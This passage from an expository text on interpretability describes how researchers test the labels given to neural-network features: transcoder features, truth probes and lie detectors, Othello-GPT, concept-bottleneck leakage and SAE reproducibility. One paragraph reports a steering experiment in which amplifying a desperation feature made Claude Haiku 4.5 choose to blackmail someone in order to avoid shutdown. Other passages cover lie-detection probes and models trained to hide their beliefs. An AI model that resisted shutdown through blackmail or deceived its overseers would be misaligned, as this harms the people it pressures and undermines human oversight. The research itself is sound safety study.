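But a list of promoted words can be misleading too. Anthropic's interpretability team gave an example in May 2026. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, two features active in its middle layers seem to mean "green". (These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation of the MLP blocks.) Both respond to text about green and have words for green in their logit lens results. Yet suppressing the first doesn't change the answer, while suppressing the second changes it from green to red.

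To find out why, the team looked at which later features each one influences. The first connects mostly to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. The second connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". So the team tried asking the model for the hex value of green while suppressing the first feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

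The first feature appears not to matter for one question but determines the answer to another. Its meaning is the same in both cases. The label "green, for use in hex codes" fits both results, and the team arrived at it before running the second test. The plain label "green" was too vague to predict either result.

The team also tested this approach on ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and a language model tried to rank that feature first. A perfect score was 0, and guessing would average 0.5. The language model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature. Adding the promoted words barely helped (0.446), but adding the later features instead improved the score to 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. These results are preliminary and come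 from a small sample, and even the best score is closer to guessing than to perfect.

The distinction can matter for safety. The team examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognised the test and refused. Two of the features activated on similar texts and promoted similar words, but one connected to features for describing a willingness to act and the other to features for acting on it. Amplifying the second feature made the model choose blackmail, while amplifying the first did not.

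## Labels learned from annotated examples

Researchers can also choose a concept first, collect examples that people have marked as having it or lacking it, and then look for a direction that separates the two groups, or train a unit to do so. They then know from the start what the dimension is supposed to represent. But the two groups usually differ in other ways too, and the dimension may follow one of those differences instead. To find out, researchers have to test it on data in which the concept and the features that usually accompany it occur separately.

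### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the LLaMA-2 language models. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. For each statement, they recorded the residual stream at the final full stop, where these models often gather information about the whole sentence. Their simplest method subtracts one average from another:

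θ = (average vector for true statements) − (average vector for false statements)

A statement's score is then θ·h, with h measured from the overall average. They also trained logistic regressions, which can find a different direction, as in the heartbeat example.

In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words. Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) tested how much of this accuracy the wording could explain by training classifiers on only the letters and words of the statements. Within the number datasets, these classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe's high score there is little evidence about the model. When Garg trained the classifiers on numbers and tested them on Spanish words, they were 49% accurate, compared with 97% for the published probes. The probes evidently detected something the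 two topics share that isn't apparent from the wording.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the direction. They gave a model two statements labeled true or false, followed by a third for it to judge. When the third was false, they added θ to its hidden states. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model becomes as confident that the false statements are true as it is about true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a θ computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The direction from logistic regression scored 0.33, although both kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well.

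However, a direction for likely text, which they had found using passages with no factual content, scored 0.70 in the same test. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish dataset, so pushing the model towards "likely" has much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". An intervention can therefore fail to separate two properties that are correlated in the data, just as a probe can.

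### What the word "not" reveals

Negated statements can test whether a probe detects truth or just likely wording. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but its words often appear together. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small nonlinear network, and trained it on several topics. It was 82.6% accurate on scientific facts, a topic it had not seen in training, but only 40.8% accurate on negated versions of such facts. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%, or 60.1% at the best of the three layers they tried.

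A small example explains how a probe can do worse than guessing. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let n be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose that the hidden state has two coordinates:

h = (Gt, Ptn)

The first coordinate tracks truth, with strength G. The second tracks whether the words go together, with strength P, because tn is 1 both for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France". If we train on affirmative statements alone, the difference of averages is (2G, 2P), and a statement's score is

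2t(G² + nP²)

For affirmative statements this always has the same sign as t. For negated ones it is 2t(G² − P²), which has the wrong sign whenever P is greater than G. If we train on equal numbers of both, the second coordinate averages to zero and we get (2G, 0), which gives the correct sign for every statement.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found a plane of this kind in several language models, with one direction for truth in general and another whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated. In their summary of *Truth is Universal*, they report that a classifier built from the plane was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

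The balance between the two directions changes as a statement passes through the network. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probe separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, but it ranked false negations above true ones almost every time (AUROC close to 0, where guessing would give 0.5). At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. The shares were about equal at layer 12. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probe worked on negations too.

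Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. The small example gives this sequence as G grows from less than P to more than P. So "truth" is a poor label for the probe's direction at layer 7, where "the words go together" predicts its values better, but a much better label for the direction that the same procedure finds in later layers.

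### Truth, instructions and role-play

Passing the negation test doesn't rule out every rival label. Truth directions transfer widely. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also work on logical transformations of those statements and on question answering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

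Ying and colleagues also prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements after this prompt as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. A probe that simply followed truth would also give reversed scores if trained on reversed labels, so the result is stronger evidence against the label "honest" than against the label "true".

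von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that set truth against one rival at a time:

- To oppose truth and likelihood, they showed the model a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer likely.
- To oppose truth and a character's beliefs, they told the model to play someone who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13.
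- To oppose truth and obedience, they asked a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. The true answer was in round brackets and the false one in square brackets.

They also had models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and placed both true and false answers after the same description of the character. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

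| Probe | Against likelihood | Against a character's belief | Against obedience | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain statements and negations | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| Same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Chat format, plus instructions to answer falsely | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

The first two probes passed the test on likelihood, so they weren't just detecting likely text. But when a false answer followed the formatting instruction and a true answer broke it, they nearly always ranked the false answer higher. Their training data had no examples where being true and being an acceptable reply differed.

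For the third probe, von Klinski and colleagues added statements about chemical symbols to the training data, along with questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience conflicted. The probe's perfect scores on the first three tests are therefore not very surprising. Its role-play score is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-played characters. But another detector, in the model Gemma 4 31B, scored close to perfect on the same three tests and only 0.171 on role-play. That detector must have responded to some other property besides truth, which nobody has yet identified.

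Lies that a model tells on request may also differ from other lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports that probes detected requested lies in 31 models but did much worse on 13 models trained to hide what they believed.

### Harder statements and changing directions

Truth directions also work poorly on statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues, for example, used statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain information about whether these statements were true, but the first probe's direction captured little of it.

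The direction a probe finds can also depend on the model's task. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles in many layers. This looks like strong evidence that the representation of truth changes when the model evaluates a statement instead of just processing it.

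An angle between two sets of probe weights can mislead, though. Suppose that the hidden states vary only along the first of two coordinates. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) then make identical predictions, although their cosine is −24/26, or about −0.92. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. In this example the corrected cosine is 1. Across their datasets, the corrected cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

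Poulis and colleagues also tested directly how well probes transfer. Probes trained on plain statements lost a lot of accuracy on the evaluated versions, but for simple facts this happened only at certain layers. The probe directions therefore do change somewhat with the task, but less than the right angles between them suggest.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Rival labels are easier to compare in a small system whose rules we know completely. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board.

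Nonlinear probes trained to label each square "black", "white" or "empty" could recover these labels from the model's hidden states, but linear probes could not. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move.

| Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
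|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter so much, let m be 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = mp

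If all four combinations of m and p are equally common, the colour is uncorrelated with either of them. As with the two coin flips earlier, a logistic regression on m and p can then do no better than give each colour a probability of 50%, whereas a nonlinear probe can multiply m and p to get the colour. This also explains the figure of 75%. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 47 + 53/2, or roughly 73%, of the time.

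Garg's comparison with the input supports the same conclusion. A classifier given only which player had placed each disc, and not any later changes of colour, was 80% accurate for black and white, so the linear probe's score doesn't show that the network keeps track of the board. For "mine" and "yours", a classifier given the same information was 81% accurate, and the linear probe made less than a tenth as many errors.

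Someone who thinks that labels are only relative could reply that both descriptions fit, since the nonlinear probe reads "black" almost perfectly and researchers can control the network with either set of labels. Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of a square and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without an edit, the network made an average of 2.72 errors. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction cut this to 0.10, and Li and colleagues' method, based on the nonlinear black-and-white probe, cut it to 0.12.

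But the network's own readouts favour "mine". Each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the residual stream, so it can use m directly but would need extra steps to obtain c. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's, switching between odd and even positions at every turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) adds that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own. Detecting "yours, next to mine" instead of "white, next to black" lets the same neuron work for both players rather than only one.

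Researchers therefore have a reason beyond taste to prefer the label "mine". It describes the network's computation better, even though people would naturally think of the board in black and white. It also stays the same from move to move, while the dimension's relation to colour reverses each time. If we looked only at positions with black to move, we would label the dimension "black" and could not discover the mistake from those data.

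Nanda and colleagues leave open the possibility that some such choices have no right answer. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is what Newton's law uses. These two labels give the same value for every input, because each quantity determines the other, whereas "mine" and "black" differ half the time.

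Even a good label may not describe everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often finds the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly, so it may use a shortcut when the board is nearly full. Editing the network's representation of the board still works at this stage, with an average of 0.112 errors instead of 1.988, so the directions still affect its output even though it may depend on them less.

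### Units trained to equal a concept

One might hope to avoid these problems by building the labels into the network. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck model as two functions in sequence. An encoder g turns an input x into a list of concept values, and a head f predicts the answer from that list:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

People annotate each training example with concepts as well as the answer, and training pushes each unit's value towards the annotation for its concept. If the head's only inputs are units such as "striped" and "has hooves", its predictions should be easy to explain.

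Suppose a model has to tell tigers from zebras using a single unit, "striped". Both animals are striped, so the concept alone allows at most 50% accuracy. But the unit might give 0.95 for every tiger and 0.99 for every zebra. Both values round to 1, so the unit detects stripes perfectly, yet the head can still separate the animals perfectly with a threshold of 0.97. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify a person as male.

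*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage towards the task as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Ĉᵢ is the unit's value, Cᵢ is the true value of the concept and Y is the answer. For the tigers and zebras, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Training allows this because it rewards a unit for containing the information in its label and doesn't penalise it for containing more. In the terms used by *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the unit can be sufficient for its concept without being minimal.

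*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of synthetic benchmarks for these models, compared four designs. For each design, it measured how much more information a predicted concept gives about the answer than the true concept does, and how much more two predicted concepts give about each other than the true ones do. Both measures are zero if the units carry no information beyond their concepts.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
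|---|---|---|
| CBM (the basic design) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM (probabilistic concepts) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These figures come from one training run per design, so small differences may not mean much. ECBM's low scores are also less impressive because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Training therefore does little to make its units carry extra information, but the units' labels don't explain its answers either.

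*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this more directly by shuffling the concept annotations among the training images, so that they have nothing to do with the pictures, and retraining the model. A model that works only through the meanings of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on one set of images and 1% on another. Any accuracy above that is leakage. An existing design called LF-CBM leaked strongly, because its head could predict the class from the exact values of the units. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

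Leakage matters most when someone tries to correct the model. Suppose someone looking at a picture of a tiger notices that "striped" is only 0.95 and sets it to 1. The head now outputs "zebra". Correcting every picture this way lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though each correction is accurate. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns of this effect and measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts.

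The simplest remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. This would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.99, but a unit could still pass on extra information by being systematically wrong, for instance if "striped" were 0 for some zebras. Another remedy penalises information that goes beyond the concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts can influence one another and the answer. All of these remedies may lower accuracy if the concepts don't contain enough information for the task. It would then make more sense to add a concept, such as "orange", than to let the "striped" unit carry that information.

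### Wrong, too narrow, or right within a range

A label can fail in different ways, and each calls for a different correction. It is wrong if the dimension follows some other property when the two differ. "Truth" is wrong for the early layers of Llama, where the probe follows whether the words go together, and replacing the label corrects this. A label is too narrow if the dimension follows the named property but also carries something else that later layers use. One can test for this by holding the property fixed and looking for remaining differences that affect the output. "Striped" is too narrow because two striped animals get different values and different answers, and adding what is missing corrects the label. A label is right only within a range if it fits some inputs and fails on others. "Black" fits the Othello direction when black is about to move but not when white is. One can either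 state the range or look for a description that covers both cases, such as "mine".

When a test fails, researchers who start from a label can also keep the label and look for a better direction. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, including those on which the separate probes had failed, and it did well on every one. In their view, failed transfer shows only that the first probe missed the general direction, and a network can contain both general and specialised directions for truth.

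This is a reasonable reply, but having thousands of dimensions can make it easy to find a direction that fits a given list of datasets. Steering results also give some reason for caution. In a smaller Llama model, adding specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, by 0.05 on average on a logarithmic scale, while adding the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that is useful to a probe but that the model doesn't use, although the steering test covered only factual questions. A label is more convincing if it also works on a kind of data that wasn't used to find the direction, as it did for von Klinski and colleagues' probe on role-play.

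Some rivals to "true" will probably survive any such test. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Better datasets can rule out some of them. But researchers have to know whether a statement is true before they use it to train or test a probe, so their data will consist almost entirely of statements people have already checked.

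Models probably represent truth because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. In real text, a direction for "agrees with reliable sources" would help nearly as much, so this explanation doesn't show which label is correct either. The two labels differ only where reliable sources are mistaken, and those are the statements that researchers are least able to mark correctly.

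## Whether a label survives retraining, fine-tuning and a change of model

A truth direction or an SAE latent usually gets its label from a single trained network. If the same dimension also appears in networks that other people trained separately and for other purposes, its meaning is unlikely to be an accident of one run or one task. The argument goes like this:

1. Separately trained networks contain dimensions that match one another.
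2. These networks differ in their random starting weights, architecture, data or training task.
3. A dimension that depended on one particular run or task would not turn up in networks without it.
4. So the matching dimensions, and the labels that describe them, don't depend on any one run or task.

The conclusion applies only to the kinds of difference covered by the second premise. If twenty networks differ only in their random seed, a dimension found in all of them doesn't depend on the seed, but it may still depend on the task. The argument also doesn't work in reverse. If only one language model had a neuron that adds "John", the label would still be true of that neuron.

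### Training the same dictionary twice

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the easiest case to test, because researchers can train several on the same frozen network and directly compare the directions of their latents, which lie in the same space. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed for their starting weights differed.

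Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and the decoder directions, which the latents add to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained with different seeds, shared only 30%.

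Two latents that just meet the cosine threshold of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. The direction u from the earlier example, which mixes "animal" and "size", has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal" and would just pass, so even shared latents may need different labels. Still, 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The measured similarities also fell into a high group and a low group, so moving the threshold a little would probably not change the results much.

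Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a detection test, against an average of 0.72. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score. On average, latents that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions. Still, someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found a latent for those country names.

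The share of matching latents also depends on the design of the SAE. It fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalise total activation agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed when they varied the size, training time or type of SAE, so those differences come from the SAEs. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not list the features the model truly uses. That is a good reason not to treat an SAE's latents as a complete or unique list, but the label for the country-name latent may still be accurate.

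Some of the disagreement may also be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface features of the text, but as a group they tended to lie in the same subspaces across seeds.

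To see how this can happen, suppose that one SAE has four latents along the coordinate axes of a four-dimensional space, and another has

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

No direction in the second set has a cosine above ½ with any axis, so the two SAEs share no latents by Paulo and Belrose's test. But both sets cover exactly the same space, so a label for the whole space, such as "days of the week", could survive a change of seed even if no label for a single latent did. We also can't tell from an SAE's performance whether its latents would recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, *Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*.

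### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, matched latents between SAEs of different sizes by their decoder directions and found no set of latents that could count as the basic ones. Reviewing this and related work, Paulo and Belrose explain that several more specific latents in a larger SAE may replace one latent in a smaller SAE, and that a "meta SAE" can break latents down further. For example, a latent for "large animal" combines the directions for "animal" and "large".

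A larger dictionary can also make an existing label less accurate. For example, an SAE may have a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent may then stay off for "lion" because the specific one already covers it, an effect researchers call absorption. The label "starts with L" now has an exception, although the language model has not changed.

### When two latents are the same

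Whether a latent has survived such a change depends on what makes two latents the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish comparisons of decoder directions, of activations and of effects on the model's output. For the activations hⱼ and hₖ of two latents, they define the similarity

ρ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together.

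Decoder similarity and activation similarity can give different results. Suppose a latent for colour words in a small SAE splits into four in a larger one, for "red", "green", "blue" and "yellow". All five have the same decoder direction, and each new latent accounts for a quarter of the old one's energy (its average squared activation). The decoder similarity between the old latent and each new one is 1, but the activation similarity is √¼, or ½. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that either measure can be 1 while the other is 0, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

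They therefore propose replacing the yes-or-no question with shares. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of its SAE's total energy. One then distributes the first SAE's weights over the second's latents so as to minimise a total, to which each unit of weight moved from latent j to latent k adds 2(1 − ρ). A further term discourages very concentrated distributions and makes the solution unique. If the colour latents were the only ones, the general latent would send a quarter of its weight to each of the four specific ones, and each of those would receive all its weight from the general one.

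Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with 64 latents each, trained on a tiny language model that writes children's stories. Two of the SAEs each had a latent whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, 98.75% of the first latent's weight was matched to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, so the second must have about 1.8 times the weight of the first. A label such as "parents" might fit both, but nearly half of the second latent's weight corresponds to other latents in the first SAE.

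The shares also depend on the text. In 91 of 120 tests, they differed significantly between stories about family and stories about animals. Each latent follows the same rule in both kinds of story, much as the BERT coordinate did with questions and novels, but two latents' rules may agree on one topic and differ on another. Suvorikova and colleagues add that a large share doesn't establish that two latents mean the same thing or affect the output equally. Their method measures how closely two latents correspond on given inputs, so even if they match on one set of stories, one label may not fit both elsewhere.

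### Dimensions shared by 162 networks

So far only the SAE has changed. To test whether dimensions recur in different networks, researchers need a way to compare representations that have different coordinates and may even have different lengths. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* does this by comparing how networks group the same pictures. The researchers showed 162 vision models 22,248 images, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the second-to-last layer. For each model, they calculated the similarity between every two images i and j from the distance between their vectors:

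Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Rotating a network's coordinates doesn't change these numbers. They then looked for a table W of non-negative numbers, with one row per image and 50 columns, such that S ≈ WWᵀ. Each column is a dimension. Since a column lists a value for each of the same 22,248 images in the same order, one can compare columns from any two models.

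To score how universal a dimension is, they paired its model's columns one-to-one with those of each other model, squared the cosine between the dimension and its partner, and averaged the results over the 161 other models. Columns of non-negative numbers always have some similarity, so they corrected the score for the similarity that remains after shuffling the images. A corrected score of 0 means the dimension matches its partners no better than chance, and 1 means it recurs exactly in every model.

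The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so a perfect score isn't realistic. Even so, no dimension came close to recurring exactly in every network. Networks with random weights scored near the bottom, so the agreement comes from training rather than from the pictures or the method.

People then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions by looking at the 64 images with the highest values on each and deciding whether these shared a kind of object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved a shared concept. The raters often disagreed (agreement between two halves of the group was typically 0.57), but noisy ratings are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

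This supports the first premise for the dimensions that recur most, which are also the ones people can name and mostly sort pictures by what is in them. But these dimensions contribute no more to a network's similarity structure than the others do. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much less of that structure the rest explained, and the loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01). Labelling only the recurring dimensions would therefore leave out much of how each network arranges its images.

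Whole representations are easier to match than single dimensions. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) reports that one can translate between the representations of separately trained networks, given some inputs known to correspond. For *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected representations from about 1,700 vision models, and they likewise describe them as encoding similar content in incompatible coordinates that researchers have to align.

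A successful translation doesn't single out any particular labels, though. It carries over the direction for "animal" and also mixtures such as u that nobody would name. As with the identifiability theorems, picking out one set of axes takes further assumptions, such as the requirement in the vision study that values be non-negative.

### The same label for people and a network

Researchers developed similar methods for people before applying them to networks. In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (2019), Zheng, Baker and colleagues used about 1.45 million odd-one-out choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. They gave each object a vector x of non-negative numbers and assumed that people pair objects i and j with probability proportional to exp(xᵢ·xⱼ). For example, suppose a tomato and a lipstick each have the value 1 for "red", a rock has 0, and the three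 have nothing else in common. The model then predicts that people will pair the tomato with the lipstick e/(e + 2), or 58%, of the time.

Fitting the choices gave 49 dimensions, with interpretations such as "animal", "made of metal" and "red". Eleven more runs with different seeds gave 47 to 50, and on average 38.75 dimensions from one run had a counterpart in another with a correlation of at least 0.8. That is a much larger share than for the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, though the tests for a match differ. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly stable results from human judgements, brain recordings and a vision-language model, with a reliability above 0.82 over 30 restarts for every dataset. These methods extract at most a few hundred dimensions rather than tens of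 thousands, which probably makes their results more stable.

The 49 dimensions were also useful for tasks other than the one that produced them. Zheng, Baker and colleagues correctly assigned 84.6% of 318 objects to one of 23 categories by looking for the most similar object. They also partly predicted people's judgments of how typical an object is of its category, with a median correlation of 0.55 across nine categories, though there was no significant correlation for animals. This is evidence that the labels don't depend on a single probing task, although all these tasks involve judging what everyday objects have in common.

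It is easy to mistake dimensions with similar labels for the same dimension. Mahner and colleagues found 68 dimensions in people's choices and 70 in VGG-16. Raters found the network's dimensions somewhat harder to interpret overall, but classed only 6 of them as unclear, compared with 5 of the dimensions from people's choices. Three further checks supported the network's labels. Heat maps showed that the relevant parts of a picture drove each dimension, images generated to maximise a dimension matched its label, and changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly had the expected effects.

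The researchers then compared the two sets of dimensions picture by picture. The best pair had a correlation of 0.80, which leaves 36% of the variance in either dimension unexplained by the other, and the rest matched less well. Both sets had a dimension for animals, and many of the same pictures scored high on both. But some pictures of animals scored very low on the network's dimension, and some pictures of natural objects, cages and mesh scored high. The network's dimension for string also included other things, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

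So "animal" describes the human dimension better than the network's. The three checks missed this because they tested whether the label fits the pictures that drive the dimension, and it does fit many of them. Looking for animal pictures with low values and other pictures with high values would have revealed the problem without any comparison with people, though the comparison made those cases easy to find.

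### What the networks have in common

Even an exact match between networks could have a common cause that has little to do with whether the label is right. If many photographs of animals include cages, networks that learn from those photographs may all acquire a dimension that responds to both animals and cages. The label "animal" would then be slightly wrong for all of them. At least 64 of the 162 vision models learned the same task, classifying the pictures in ImageNet, a standard dataset. By the study's own account, its models also lean towards tasks that people find useful, and its pictures show everyday objects.

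The training task could affect what a dimension represents. Suppose each picture has two independent properties: c is 1 for cats and −1 for cars, and b is 3 for bright pictures and −3 for dark ones. An autoencoder that has to compress each picture into a single number and reconstruct both properties from it with a linear rule does better to keep b, because losing b adds an average squared error of 9 and losing c adds only 1. A classifier that has to tell cats from cars needs c instead, so the label "cat" fits its only dimension but not the autoencoder's. If both networks had room for two numbers, the autoencoder would need to keep c as well, so the difference comes from the task and the limited space together.

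The best evidence from real networks comes from 25 of the vision models, which had the same architecture and training pictures but different tasks. One task was denoising, which is close to an autoencoder's task because the network has to output a clean version of the picture. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that the object classifier's dimensions had the highest universality score of the 25 and the denoising network's had the lowest, with a difference of 0.125. Networks for recognising objects or scenes scored highest as a group, followed by those for three-dimensional and geometric tasks and then those for two-dimensional ones. The type of task explained about 60% of the variance in scores.

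Across all 8,100 dimensions, universality had a correlation of 0.63 with how well a dimension separates kinds of object. The denoising network's low score therefore suggests that it probably doesn't organise pictures mainly by kind, though it could still have a dimension for animals. This agrees with Bau and colleagues' finding that a network trained to add colour had few colour detectors. The content of the training pictures may also affect the score. Among four otherwise identical networks, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored up to 0.106.

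The 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures included several architectures, but architecture had no significant effect on universality. Training on a much larger version of ImageNet had no significant effect either. The vision study therefore gives good reason to think that the recurring dimensions don't depend on a particular run or architecture, but much less reason to think they would survive a change to a task that doesn't reward recognising objects.

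A defender of the fixed-content view can reply that we should expect a common cause. Animals differ from other things in many ways at once, so a dimension for them is useful for many purposes. On theories such as Dretske's, a dimension gets its content from a connection with the world that proved useful in learning, so it could have the same content wherever the same connection was useful. The researchers favour an explanation of this kind, in which universal dimensions reflect the visual world.

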